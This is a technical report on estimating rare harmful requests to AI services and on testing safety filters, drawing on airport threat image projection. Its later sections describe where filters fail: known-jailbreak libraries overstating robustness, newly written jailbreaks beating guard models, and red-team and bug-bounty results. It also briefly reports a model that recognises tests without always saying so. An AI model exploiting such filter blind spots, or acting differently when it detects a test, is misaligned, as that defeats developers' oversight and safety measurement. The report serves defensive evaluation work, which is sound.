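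The rule of three gives a more realistic margin. If all 3,000 sampled low-scoring requests are harmless, the low-scoring group could still contain up to 9,900 harmful ones. That is about ten times the limit from a random sample of 30,000 with no harmful requests. Guided sampling gives a much better estimate of the harm the score can detect, but a weaker guarantee about harm it can't.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's answers. To estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt, the method draws answers from a second, less safe model and reweights them. It has a similar weakness, because it is hard to build an unsafe model that gives the same kinds of harmful answers as the model under study.

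A score from a model that works differently from the filter would help find harmful inputs that the filter misses, as would a signal that doesn't depend on content. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behavior. Tracking mood is a sensible way to find answers that upset people, but it would probably be useless for finding misuse, since an attacker who gets what they wanted has no reason to be unhappy. Another option is to plant known harmful requests in the traffic and measure how often the filter catches them, which doesn't require searching for real misses.

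### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

The language model that labels the sample makes mistakes too. If its hit rate is h, its false-alarm rate is f and the true share of harmful items is π, the share it labels harmful is

p = hπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives (p − f)/(h − f). Since specificity is 1 − f, this is the same as

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (hit rate + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. The table shows the correction for a labeller with a 90% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

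| True share of harmful items | Share labelled harmful | Share of those labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 47% |
| 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.9% |

The correction hardly matters when harm is common. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, it changed the estimate from 26.1% to 26.5%. But when the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the uncorrected estimate is about 100 times too high.

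The formula removes the whole error only if the developer knows the labeller's false-alarm rate almost exactly. Suppose that rate is 0.1% and 1 request in 100,000 is harmful. A developer who believes the false-alarm rate is 0.099% will estimate about 2 harmful requests in 100,000, and one who believes it is 0.102% will get a negative number. To get the standard error of the false-alarm rate down to 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 10 million harmless items with known labels, and that error is still as large as the rate of harmful requests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a labeller with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, sets the corrected estimate to zero whenever the labeller flags less than 3.2% of items.

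Correcting for a labeller's errors may not work if the labeller misses too much. The automated judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) caught only about a fifth of the faults in AI agents handling transactions. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true rate from that. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when the hit rate is not far above the false-alarm rate, because it divides by the difference between the two, which is then close to zero.

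For very rare harm, having people check every item that the labeller flags is more practical. In a random sample of a million requests, 10 of them harmful, the labeller in the table would flag 9 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. Reading them all would take about 34 hours. If the reviewers recognise all 9 harmful requests, the developer can divide 9 by the labeller's hit rate, 0.9, to estimate the total of 10. But fewer than 1% of the requests the reviewers read would be harmful, so they would probably miss some as well.

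The labeller's hit rate also has to hold for the requests the filter missed. A labeller that catches 90% of harmful requests in an ordinary test might catch only 30% of those, and an estimate that assumed 90% would then be a third of the true number. Dobi and colleagues partly address this by having people check a random part of the same daily sample, because error rates from a convenient test set can be wrong for real content. The choice of labeller also matters. In one policy area, the hit rates of the models they tested ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above.

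### What developers have published about rare conversations

Several estimates from 2025 and 2026 concern users' wellbeing.

| What the developer looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% | 0.01% | |
| Signs of suicidal thinking or planning (OpenAI) | 0.15% | 0.05% | |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 0.15% | 0.03% | |
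| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality (Anthropic) | | | Under 0.1% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user (Anthropic) | | | About 0.3% |

The share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that contain the same signs. The two figures for suicide also use different definitions. The figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

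OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms for its detectors to find a useful share of these conversations. But it did not publish the detectors' hit or false-alarm rates, so readers can't correct the estimates.

The Anthropic figures come from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations. They studied how talking to an AI could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. They mostly measured the potential for such harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. Anthropic puts the rate of severe cases at 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

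According to the newsletter theslowai, the classifiers agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. A classifier could reach 95% agreement with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is 50 times the rate of severe cases. The false-alarm rate on real conversations must have been far lower, or the classifiers would have flagged many more conversations. Even so, most of the conversations flagged as severe could be false alarms, and the agreement figure is little help in estimating how many severe cases the classifiers missed.

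Privacy makes such labels hard to check. In an earlier study, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with human raters' labels only on conversations that users had chosen to share, for example by sending feedback or reporting a bug, and these users may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but caution that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

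OpenAI has also estimated how often its own models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking real conversations with an older model and having a new model write the next answer. Across four releases in the GPT-5 series, this method predicted misbehaviour after release better than tests on conversations chosen for their difficulty. In a related study, OpenAI applied the method to about 100,000 public conversations from WildChat and compared the results with at least about 200,000 real conversations per model. By the rule of three, if a behaviour never appears in 200,000 conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 67,000.

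For the simulated releases, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. Someone planning an attack has an obvious reason to turn data sharing off, so an estimate of misuse from these conversations would probably be too low. Excluding users who don't share data may matter little when estimating how often a model makes ordinary mistakes.

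## How threat image projection works at airports and what it achieves

Bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that an airport can't use real ones to estimate how many its officers would miss. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts pictures of fictional threats into the X-ray images that officers check during their normal work. Airports use it to show officers threats more often, give them feedback and measure how well they detect threats. There is good evidence that TIP measures detection, but much less evidence that it improves detection.

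### One projected threat, step by step

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied a system for cabin bags at a European airport. It works as follows:

1. An officer logs in at the X-ray machine with a personal ID, so that the system can record each answer under the right name.
2. The system selects a passenger's bag at random and draws a picture of a threat from a library.
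3. It merges the picture with the X-ray image of the bag, at a random position.
4. The officer searches the image as usual and presses a button on seeing something suspicious.
5. A message immediately tells the officer whether the system had projected a threat.
6. If it had, the officer checks the same bag again without the projected threat, since the bag could still contain a real one. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

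Officers can also learn of their misses. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that appears when an officer has not reacted to a projected threat within a set time.

Airports usually project threats into 1% to 4% of bags. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied aimed for 2.9%, so an officer who checked 150 bags in a 20-minute turn would see about four projected threats. Each of its two types of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 pictures, which showed about 250 objects from four angles. Bombs made up 60% to 65% of the pictures, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items.

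Some systems instead show a complete, prepared image of a bag with a threat inside. Staff can inspect these images in advance and remove any that look wrong. They can also include prepared images of harmless bags, which lets them measure false alarms and therefore d′. Ordinary TIP gives only a hit rate. The system in the study by Buser and colleagues also counted how many other bags officers rejected, but these weren't all false alarms, because many of the bags broke the rules on liquids or electronics. Prepared images work only where officers can't see the actual bag, because otherwise they would notice that it doesn't match the screen.

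The idea is older than airport screening. The psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar operators and factory inspectors. In the United States, TIP grew out of a 1990 law that required the Federal Aviation Administration to improve the human side of airport security. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, expected that without TIP, officers would forget how to examine a suspicious object. They also expected officers to grow reluctant to flag bags, because nearly every flag would turn out to be a false alarm with unpleasant consequences.

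### Whether more frequent threats help

The best evidence that inserted targets improve detection comes from the laboratory. Becker and colleagues had students search displays for rare letters and mixed in extra displays with known targets. After each extra display, a red circle marked the target. In an experiment with 81 students, the hit rate on the ordinary displays rose from 69% to 74%, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

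Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that people became better at finding targets, but a slightly looser threshold could also explain it. If the curves for targets and harmless items are equally wide, loosening the threshold enough to raise hits from 69% to 74% would raise a false-alarm rate of 1% only to about 1.5%. An experiment of this size could miss such a small rise.

The benefit was also narrow. When students searched for both Ts and Os but the extra targets were all one letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at objects resembling the target they had seen most often in the extra displays, but did not search more of the display before giving up, which may explain why the benefit was narrow. An officer who sees many projected guns may therefore get better at finding guns but not an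 unfamiliar kind of bomb. The benefit may spread further at a checkpoint than it did with letters, because real threats share some features and people can search for a broad category such as weapons.

The extra targets made up 17% to 25% of what the students saw, far more than TIP adds at an airport. If the system in the study by Buser and colleagues drew evenly from its libraries, it projected a gun into 0.3% to 0.4% of bags and any particular object into about 1 bag in 8,600. Laboratory volunteers still missed many threats at a prevalence of 2%, so TIP does not raise prevalence enough to remove the effect of rarity, though it might reduce it. In the phone game Airport Scanner, detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so showing a threat once in a few hundred bags instead of almost never could improve detection substantially.

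Direct evidence from airports is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which threat detection rose at airports that had adopted TIP, compared with those that had not. Officers also said that TIP made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system may also train their staff better, and much of the data that could show whether TIP caused the rise is secret.

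Inserted targets have not clearly helped in other jobs. In an experiment in *CCTV*, a Security Journal article, 73 people watched a 90-minute surveillance video of an industrial plant. Some saw inserted objects that resembled the events they had to detect, some saw unrelated objects, and the rest saw none. The results suggested that the objects improved alertness, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only about 24 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It is also unclear whether a result from moving video applies to X-ray images. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen. This is a demanding comparison because a second reader already catches some of the first reader's misses.

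### What feedback does for officers, and a risk

TIP partly offsets the run of false alarms that would otherwise make officers reluctant to flag bags. Suppose an officer checks 10,000 bags, 290 of them with projected threats, and flags 90% of the threats and 5% of the harmless bags. The officer then makes 261 correct flags and raises about 490 false alarms, so about a third of the flags are correct. The officer also finds out about many of the 29 misses.

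It is less clear how much the feedback itself improves detection. In one experiment, Becker and colleagues gave about half of the students feedback on the extra targets. Those students found 75% of the rare targets, and the others found 68%. But their advantage was not reliably larger in the part of the experiment with extra targets than in the part without, so some of it may be a chance difference between the groups. Extra targets helped even without feedback, though only for the letter that appeared most often among them. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because people who miss an inserted target don't otherwise know it was there.

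Feedback can also do harm. As Buser and colleagues explain, Schwaninger warned in 2009 that officers who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them that it projected nothing. In the example above, the flagged bags with no projected threat most need a careful search, because they are 18 times as likely as an average bag to contain a real threat. But if 1 bag in a million contained a real threat, only about 1 in 56,000 of these flagged bags would contain one, so searching them less carefully would almost never have bad consequences.

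Covert tests reduce this risk. An auditor tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint, so officers learn that a bag without a projected threat can still contain a prohibited item. Covert tests also cover pat-downs and hand searches, which TIP can't test.

### How many projected threats it takes to judge an officer

An officer who detects 80% of projected threats in the long run could easily score 72% or 88% on a given set of 100 by chance. European Union rules require extra training for officers whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores. It therefore matters how much of the difference between two scores is luck.

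Buser and colleagues measured this with 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 officers over four years. They used a standard measure called reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

To estimate it, they repeatedly split each officer's results into two random halves and calculated how closely the two scores agreed across officers. A longer test is more reliable because luck evens out. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have a reliability of

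kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted the airport's data closely. In the first half-year, 93 projected threats gave a reliability of 0.7, so four times as many would give 0.9. The table shows how many projected threats each officer needed and what share of officers saw fewer.

| Reliability | Threats needed, first half-year | Officers with too few | Threats needed, last half-year | Officers with too few |
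|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups of officers, for example to evaluate new equipment. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining. In the last half-year, more than four fifths of the officers had seen too few projected threats to reach 0.8. An airport that judged them on those six months alone would have sent some officers to retraining because of bad luck.

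The earlier study by Hofer and Schwaninger was less encouraging. According to Buser and colleagues, it found a reliability above 0.7 for checked baggage but no higher than 0.58 for cabin baggage. The system for checked baggage used whole prepared images, which may explain part of the gap. Hofer and Schwaninger also compared scores from odd and even days without correcting for each set having only about half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula, which makes this correction, raises 0.58 to about 0.73, so their best result for cabin baggage probably understates the reliability of the full data.

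### Whether scores predict the detection of real items

A reliable score could still measure the wrong skill, such as recognising artificial pictures. Buser and colleagues therefore compared officers' TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests at the same airport. They used each officer's TIP results from the six months before and after each covert test, and allowed for the type of item, the checkpoint, the type of X-ray machine and the test's difficulty.

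Officers found the item in 79% of the covert tests, and their odds of finding it were about 1.46 times as high for each standard deviation increase in TIP score. If an officer with an average score passes a test 79% of the time, an officer one standard deviation above average would pass about 85% of the time, and one a standard deviation below would pass about 72% of the time.

The difficulty of the test affected the hit rate much more than the officer's score did. For an average officer looking for a gun, the statistical model gives a hit rate of 82% in the simplest tests and 35% in the most complex ones, at the same checkpoint and with the same machine. This may help explain why covert tests at different airports give such different results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. A miss rate from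 covert tests is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditors also describe how well they hid the items.

An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues (2017) found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP scores and covert-test results in one data set and no correlation in another. One possible reason is that covert tests are rare. The officers in the study by Buser and colleagues averaged only 2.5 each in four years, and a record that short depends mostly on luck and on which tests the officer got. Even a perfect measure of skill would correlate weakly with it. The larger study is better evidence that TIP scores reflect a real ability, although it covers only one airport.

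TIP scores are more useful for comparisons than for estimating how many real threats officers catch. Hit rates were higher on projected threats than in covert tests, so an officer who scores 90% on TIP should expect to find fewer than 90% of real bombs. A constant overestimate matters little when comparing working conditions. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month trial in which officers checked images for up to an hour at a time, although European rules normally limit them to 20 minutes. Their hit rate fell over time only when they had to check many images per minute. Covert tests could hardly have shown this, because an airport carries out far too few of them.

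### Rising scores and familiar pictures

Officers needed twice as many projected threats for a reliable score at the end of the four-year study as at the beginning, probably because of a ceiling effect. The average hit rate rose from below 90% to about 90% or higher over that time. When nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, the test no longer separates good officers from very good ones.

For example, suppose officers' true hit rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A score based on 100 projected threats then has a reliability of about 0.7. If the average rises to 95% and the standard deviation shrinks to 2 points, the reliability drops to about 0.46, because the real differences between officers shrink more than the effect of luck on each score. The airport's data followed this pattern.

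Buser and colleagues could not tell whether officers had improved through training and experience or had come to recognise the pictures. An average officer saw about 345 projected threats per half-year, or about 2,800 over the four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year. At that minimum rate, the officer would have seen each object about four times on average, from different angles and in different bags. Cormier and Fobes raised this concern in 1996 and planned to test whether officers remembered repeated images.

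An airport could check whether officers are recognizing familiar pictures by comparing hit rates on new and old pictures of similar difficulty. It could also check whether covert-test results improve along with TIP scores. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more pictures, starting with the easiest, when the average hit rate approaches 90%. This would restore the differences between officers' scores but make scores from before and after the change hard to compare.

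### Pictures that look wrong

Officers can also detect a projected threat because the image looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The officers saw artefacts in 24% of the images, where the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. They also rated 26% as unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. At least one of these faults was present in 34% of the images.

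Most of the faults came from projecting threats onto loose items in trays. Officers found a fault in 65% of those images, but in only 8% of the images where the threat was in a bag. Airports could make TIP more realistic by projecting more threats into bags. They should still project some onto trays, because officers might otherwise pay less attention to trays.

Although a third of the images were unrealistic, artefacts seem to have had little effect on scores. In a follow-up study, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 other officers search the same 600 images, with and without the threats. Threats at an odd angle were about 6.5 percentage points easier to detect. Threats that seemed to pass through another object were no easier, perhaps because officers notice the problem only after they have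 spotted the threat. About one image in six had a threat at an odd angle, so removing that fault would raise the overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

TIP scores overestimate real detection mainly because the system often puts threats in simple, uncluttered bags, where they are easy to see. Someone smuggling a bomb would probably choose a cluttered bag. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of simple bags and trays, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. Both studies used images from older machines with a single view, and the problem may be different on newer machines that show bags in three dimensions.

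### Whether TIP cures the low-prevalence effect or only measures detection

A TIP score shows how well officers detect threats that appear in about 3% of bags, so a high score doesn't prove that they have overcome the low-prevalence effect. If officers can't tell projected threats from real ones, they should search for both in the same way, and TIP raises the prevalence they experience and measures how well they detect threats at that prevalence. But if they have learned to recognise projected threats, they could score well on TIP and still miss real threats because they expect never to see one.

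The gap between TIP scores and covert-test results can't show whether rarity makes officers miss real threats. Officers may find fewer real items because they don't expect them, or because auditors hide them better than the TIP system does. The two scores are correlated, so officers who are good at finding projected threats also tend to be good at finding real ones, but rarity could still lower everyone's performance on real threats.

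A randomised trial could test whether more frequent projection helps officers find real threats. An airport could randomly assign weeks to a low or high rate of projection and compare officers' hit rates on covert tests of similar difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 79% to 85%, it would need about 1,300 covert tests, slightly more than Buser and colleagues had from four years. Several airports could run the trial together. Until then, TIP is best seen as a good way to compare officers, and it may also help them find real threats.

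### Short bursts of frequent targets

Another way to raise prevalence is to show a short burst of frequent targets with feedback, which was the only change that helped in the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. According to Becker and colleagues, volunteers searched bags for rare guns and knives, and partway through they completed a block in which half the bags contained a weapon. The benefit carried over to the rest of the task, even though the guns and knives there were different examples from those in the burst.

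Becker and colleagues compared bursts with scattered targets and found similar benefits. Neither clearly raised false alarms, although the burst in the 2007 experiments had. The scattered method did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. It also used 50 extra targets, compared with about 25 in the burst.

Bursts would avoid some of TIP's problems. Officers could do them on a separate computer before starting at the X-ray machine, with prepared images that staff had already checked. Officers would then get no messages during live screening suggesting that a flagged bag was safe. But bursts can't measure how officers perform on live bags, so an airport would still need TIP or many more covert tests.

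Time is a greater obstacle. At about six seconds per image and three seconds for feedback, a burst of 50 images takes seven and a half minutes, which is too long to repeat before every 20-minute turn. A burst at the start of each shift would be more practical if its effect lasted long enough. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, volunteers did only 125 ordinary searches after the burst, fewer than a screener does in one busy turn.

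## Planting test inputs in AI filters

A planted test input is a known harmful request that a developer inserts into a filter's live traffic to see whether the filter catches it. Threat image projection (TIP) tests airport officers in a similar way, using fictional threats. TIP is also meant to show officers targets more often and give them feedback, but measurement is its most useful purpose for an AI filter. More frequent targets could help only the people who review the filter's flags, and developers already give filters the equivalent of feedback without planting test inputs.

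### More frequent targets

Planting more harmful requests may make human reviewers more alert, but it can't improve a fixed classifier's detection. In the two-stage example, reviewers read about 5,100 flagged requests a day, of which 95 are harmful. Planting another 460 a day would raise the harmful share from 2% to 10% and add about 15 hours to the 170 hours of daily reading.

The benefit is hard to predict, but if the reviewers' miss rate fell from 40% to 30%, they would recognise 9 or 10 more real harmful requests each day. If the planted requests loosen their threshold but leave their d′ at 2.5, they would also wrongly confirm about 120 harmless requests a day instead of 60. That could be a bad trade-off if each confirmed flag closes someone's account, but a good one if it only leads to a second look.

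With planted requests, reviewers would also learn about some of their misses. The requests should cover every kind of harm that reviewers need to recognise, because adding targets of one kind mainly helps people find more of that kind.

### Feedback as training data

A classifier learns from a miss only when its developer retrains it, so the counterpart of TIP's feedback is training on invented harmful examples. X-ray detection software has been trained this way for years. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues, 2016) describes researchers who projected threats into harmless images because real threats were too rare to train on. They varied the threats' position, orientation and density so that the software would depend less on particular pictures. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (Akcay and Breckon, 2020) cites several studies in which projected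 threats improved detection.

Training on projected threats still works less well than training on real ones. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Bhowmik, Wang and Gaus (2019) trained software to find guns, gun parts and knives, using the same number of images each time. The table gives their best model's mean average precision, which combines precision and hit rate across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1.

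| Training images | Score on real threats | Score on projected threats |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Half real, half projected | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Projected threats | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Part of the shortfall probably comes from a lack of variety, because the projected images used only 123 different objects. The last column matters more for planning a planted test. Software trained on real images and software trained on projected ones got the same score on projected threats, even though the software trained on projected images was much worse at finding real threats.

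Developers of AI filters face the same shortage of real examples and solve it the same way. Cunningham and colleagues trained their weapons filters on synthetic exchanges. For Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and repeatedly added new attacks from automated attackers. More data of the same kind eventually stops helping. Cunningham and colleagues' probe did no better when they trained it on more than about a quarter of their data.

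Planting test inputs doesn't require live traffic. A planted test could show a developer which kinds of example to write next, but the developer shouldn't train the classifier on the planted inputs themselves, because it may then recognise those inputs without having learned to recognise others like them.

### A planted test, step by step

A scheme for measuring a filter's hit rate could work like this:

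1. The developer writes a library of harmful requests and sorts them by type of harm, such as ransomware or nerve agents. For a filter that monitors AI agents, the library needs whole scripted sessions.
2. For each harmful request, the same writer produces a harmless control on the same subject, with a similar length and style.
3. A program sends both through the routes that customers use, including every app, platform and type of account. It records which inputs are planted in a place that neither the filter nor the reviewers can see.
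4. Whatever the filter decides, another program stops any real answer from getting out. If the filter also reads answers, the developer runs a prepared answer through the model instead of letting it write a new one.
5. The developer calculates the hit rate for each type of harm, and the false-alarm rate for the matching controls.
6. The developer removes all planted inputs from training data, usage statistics and the records that lead to account bans.

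Scripted sessions matter because a filter may need time to recognise an attack. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's cybersecurity filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit software flaws, but only after an average of 27 turns, so a single planted message would have been a poor test of it. Removing planted inputs afterwards matters because real harmful requests are rare. If a service gets 100 harmful requests a day, leaving 400 planted ones in one day's data would make harmful requests look five times as common as they are.

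Harmless controls help show whether a filter that catches more harmful requests has become better at telling them from harmless ones. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the planted harmful requests and flags 5% of the controls. After an update, it catches 98% and flags 11%. Its d′, which measures how well it separates the two kinds of request, is 3.3 both times, so the update only lowered the threshold for flagging. Without the controls, the developer might have mistaken the higher catch rate for a better filter.

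Each control also needs a label for whether the developer wants the filter to block it, because the filter deliberately blocks some harmless questions as a safety margin. These labels go out of date. For example, when Anthropic redrew the boundary of its biology filter in August, it no longer wanted the filter to block many of the harmless questions that had been in that margin.

### Why use live traffic

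A developer could measure a fixed classifier's hit rate just as well on a copy, away from real users, but planting inputs in live traffic also tests everything around the classifier. For example, planted inputs would have quickly revealed that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for some contractors. A working filter with a hit rate of 95% would miss five independent inputs in a row only about three times in 10 million, so five straight misses on one route are strong evidence that the filter is off there.

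Repeating the same test inputs every day helps detect changes in the system, though it doesn't make the estimated hit rate more precise. If the filter misses inputs it caught yesterday, something in the system has changed.

### How far 400 inputs go

If a filter's true hit rate is H and the developer plants n independent inputs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(H(1 − H)/n)

With 400 inputs and a true hit rate of 95%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way. That is precise enough for an overall score, but a sample of 400 includes few inputs for each type of harm.

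| Types of harm | Inputs of each type | Margin for each type, in points | If the filter catches all of one type, its hit rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | ±2 | 99% |
| 4 | 100 | ±4 | 97% |
| 8 | 50 | ±6 | 94% |
| 20 | 20 | about ±10 | 86% |

The developer would need about 3,650 inputs to get a margin of 2 points on each of eight types. Sending that many is easy on a service with 10 million requests a day, but writing them is harder because rewordings of one request tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 400 inputs are 40 requests in ten wordings each, and results for different wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The 400 inputs then give only about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the overall margin grows to 5 points.

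An overall hit rate also gives every miss the same weight. In a draft published after Fable 5's return, Anthropic proposed rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A developer could weight misses similarly.

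The seriousness of a miss can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A library of test inputs therefore needs regular pruning, or its score will increasingly reflect requests that no longer matter.

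### Golden sets and hidden test items

Social media companies already check content moderation using golden sets, which are collections of posts that experts have carefully labelled. A company compares the labels given by other people and programs with the experts' labels. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a golden set for adult content, with a good balance of violating and harmless items. Each version of the set is fixed and tied to a particular version of the policy, which avoids outdated labels.

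Pinterest also looks for gaps in its golden set by training a model to predict whether an item is already in it. The company then sends experts the items with the lowest predicted probability. The same method could help a filter's developer find harmful requests unlike any in its library, but only if someone has already detected them.

On the golden set, language models judged adult content about as well as one non-expert person, but not as well as an expert. Dobi and colleagues write that Pinterest also uses golden sets to test the models that estimate how common violations are. A model must meet a minimum standard before Pinterest publishes a new measurement internally, and the company later retests it on refreshed sets in case the model, the policy or the content has changed.

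These are separate tests, more like an exam than like TIP. Reverse quality sampling is closer to TIP, because a company puts posts it has already reviewed back through the normal review process without telling the reviewers. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a trust and safety professional association, warns that the posts must look exactly like ordinary ones. This is difficult if reviewers normally check a user's history, or if an old post describes an emergency that has since passed. A planted AI request would be similarly hard to disguise if it came from an account with no history.

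### Known attacks and new ones

The library of test inputs is the weakest part of the analogy with TIP, because it holds attacks that somebody has already thought of, while real attackers look for ones the developer hasn't. Airport officers do better on projected threats than in covert tests, and the gap is probably larger for AI filters because attackers can try many variations.

Testing with known jailbreaks can greatly overstate how well safeguards block new ones, as two tests of Fable 5's launch safeguards show. An outside partner sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them, so a test library made up of those 30 jailbreaks would have given the safeguards a perfect score. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a new jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to answer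 requests of this kind.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open filters on published prompts and on 145 newly written ones. The best filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91% of the published prompts correctly but only 34% of the new ones (with a margin of error of about 8 points). The comparison isn't quite fair, because many of the published prompts were harmless and nearly all the new ones were harmful. But even if the filter judged every harmless prompt correctly, it must have caught more than 80% of the published harmful prompts, compared with about a third of the new ones.

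Young suggests that the filters may have been trained on the published prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many of them presented a harmful request as business or research. Another filter, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, scored only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts, so a filter's score on known attacks doesn't reliably show how much worse it will do on new ones.

A classifier can also learn to recognise the style of a collection instead of the harm in it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996. When Fomin tested each collection on a probe trained without it, the area fell to 0.912. Another classifier could identify which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Several collections contained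 only harmful prompts, so the probes could learn to treat the style of those collections as a sign of harm.

Matched controls make style less useful as a shortcut, because harmful and harmless inputs then share it. But among five collections that contained both kinds of input, the probe's performance still dropped by 12.5 points when the collection was left out of its training data. A developer should therefore use several writers and keep some writers' work out of training altogether. Cunningham and colleagues similarly tested their probe only on attacks by people whose work was not in the training data.

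The model behind the filter may also recognise a test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, does this at significant rates and doesn't always mention it. If the model refuses a planted request because it looks like a test, the combined system will seem safer than it is, so the developer should score the filter's decisions separately from the model's refusals.

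### Red-teaming as a covert test

Red-teaming is similar to covert testing at airports. People try to get past an AI system's safeguards with the developer's permission, either for a fee or for bug bounty rewards. Unlike a planted test, red-teaming can find attacks that aren't in any library. The table lists recent results from Cunningham and colleagues and from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.

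| Safeguards tested | Testers | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Paid testers | About 1,700 hours | One serious weakness, after 30 hours; no universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, cybersecurity | UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single requests within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks |
| Similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 | Public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks that each worked on one task; none universal |
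| Fable 5, cybersecurity | Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 | Trajectory Labs | About five days to adapt an earlier method, five more seeking a universal one | One difficult task and several simpler ones; none universal |
| Similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 | 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |

These results don't show what share of real attacks the filter would catch. The public bounty had two successes in about 100,000 attempts, but entrants could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's developer interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and many attempts were probably variations on the same failed idea. The institute also warns that the hours it reports don't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models.

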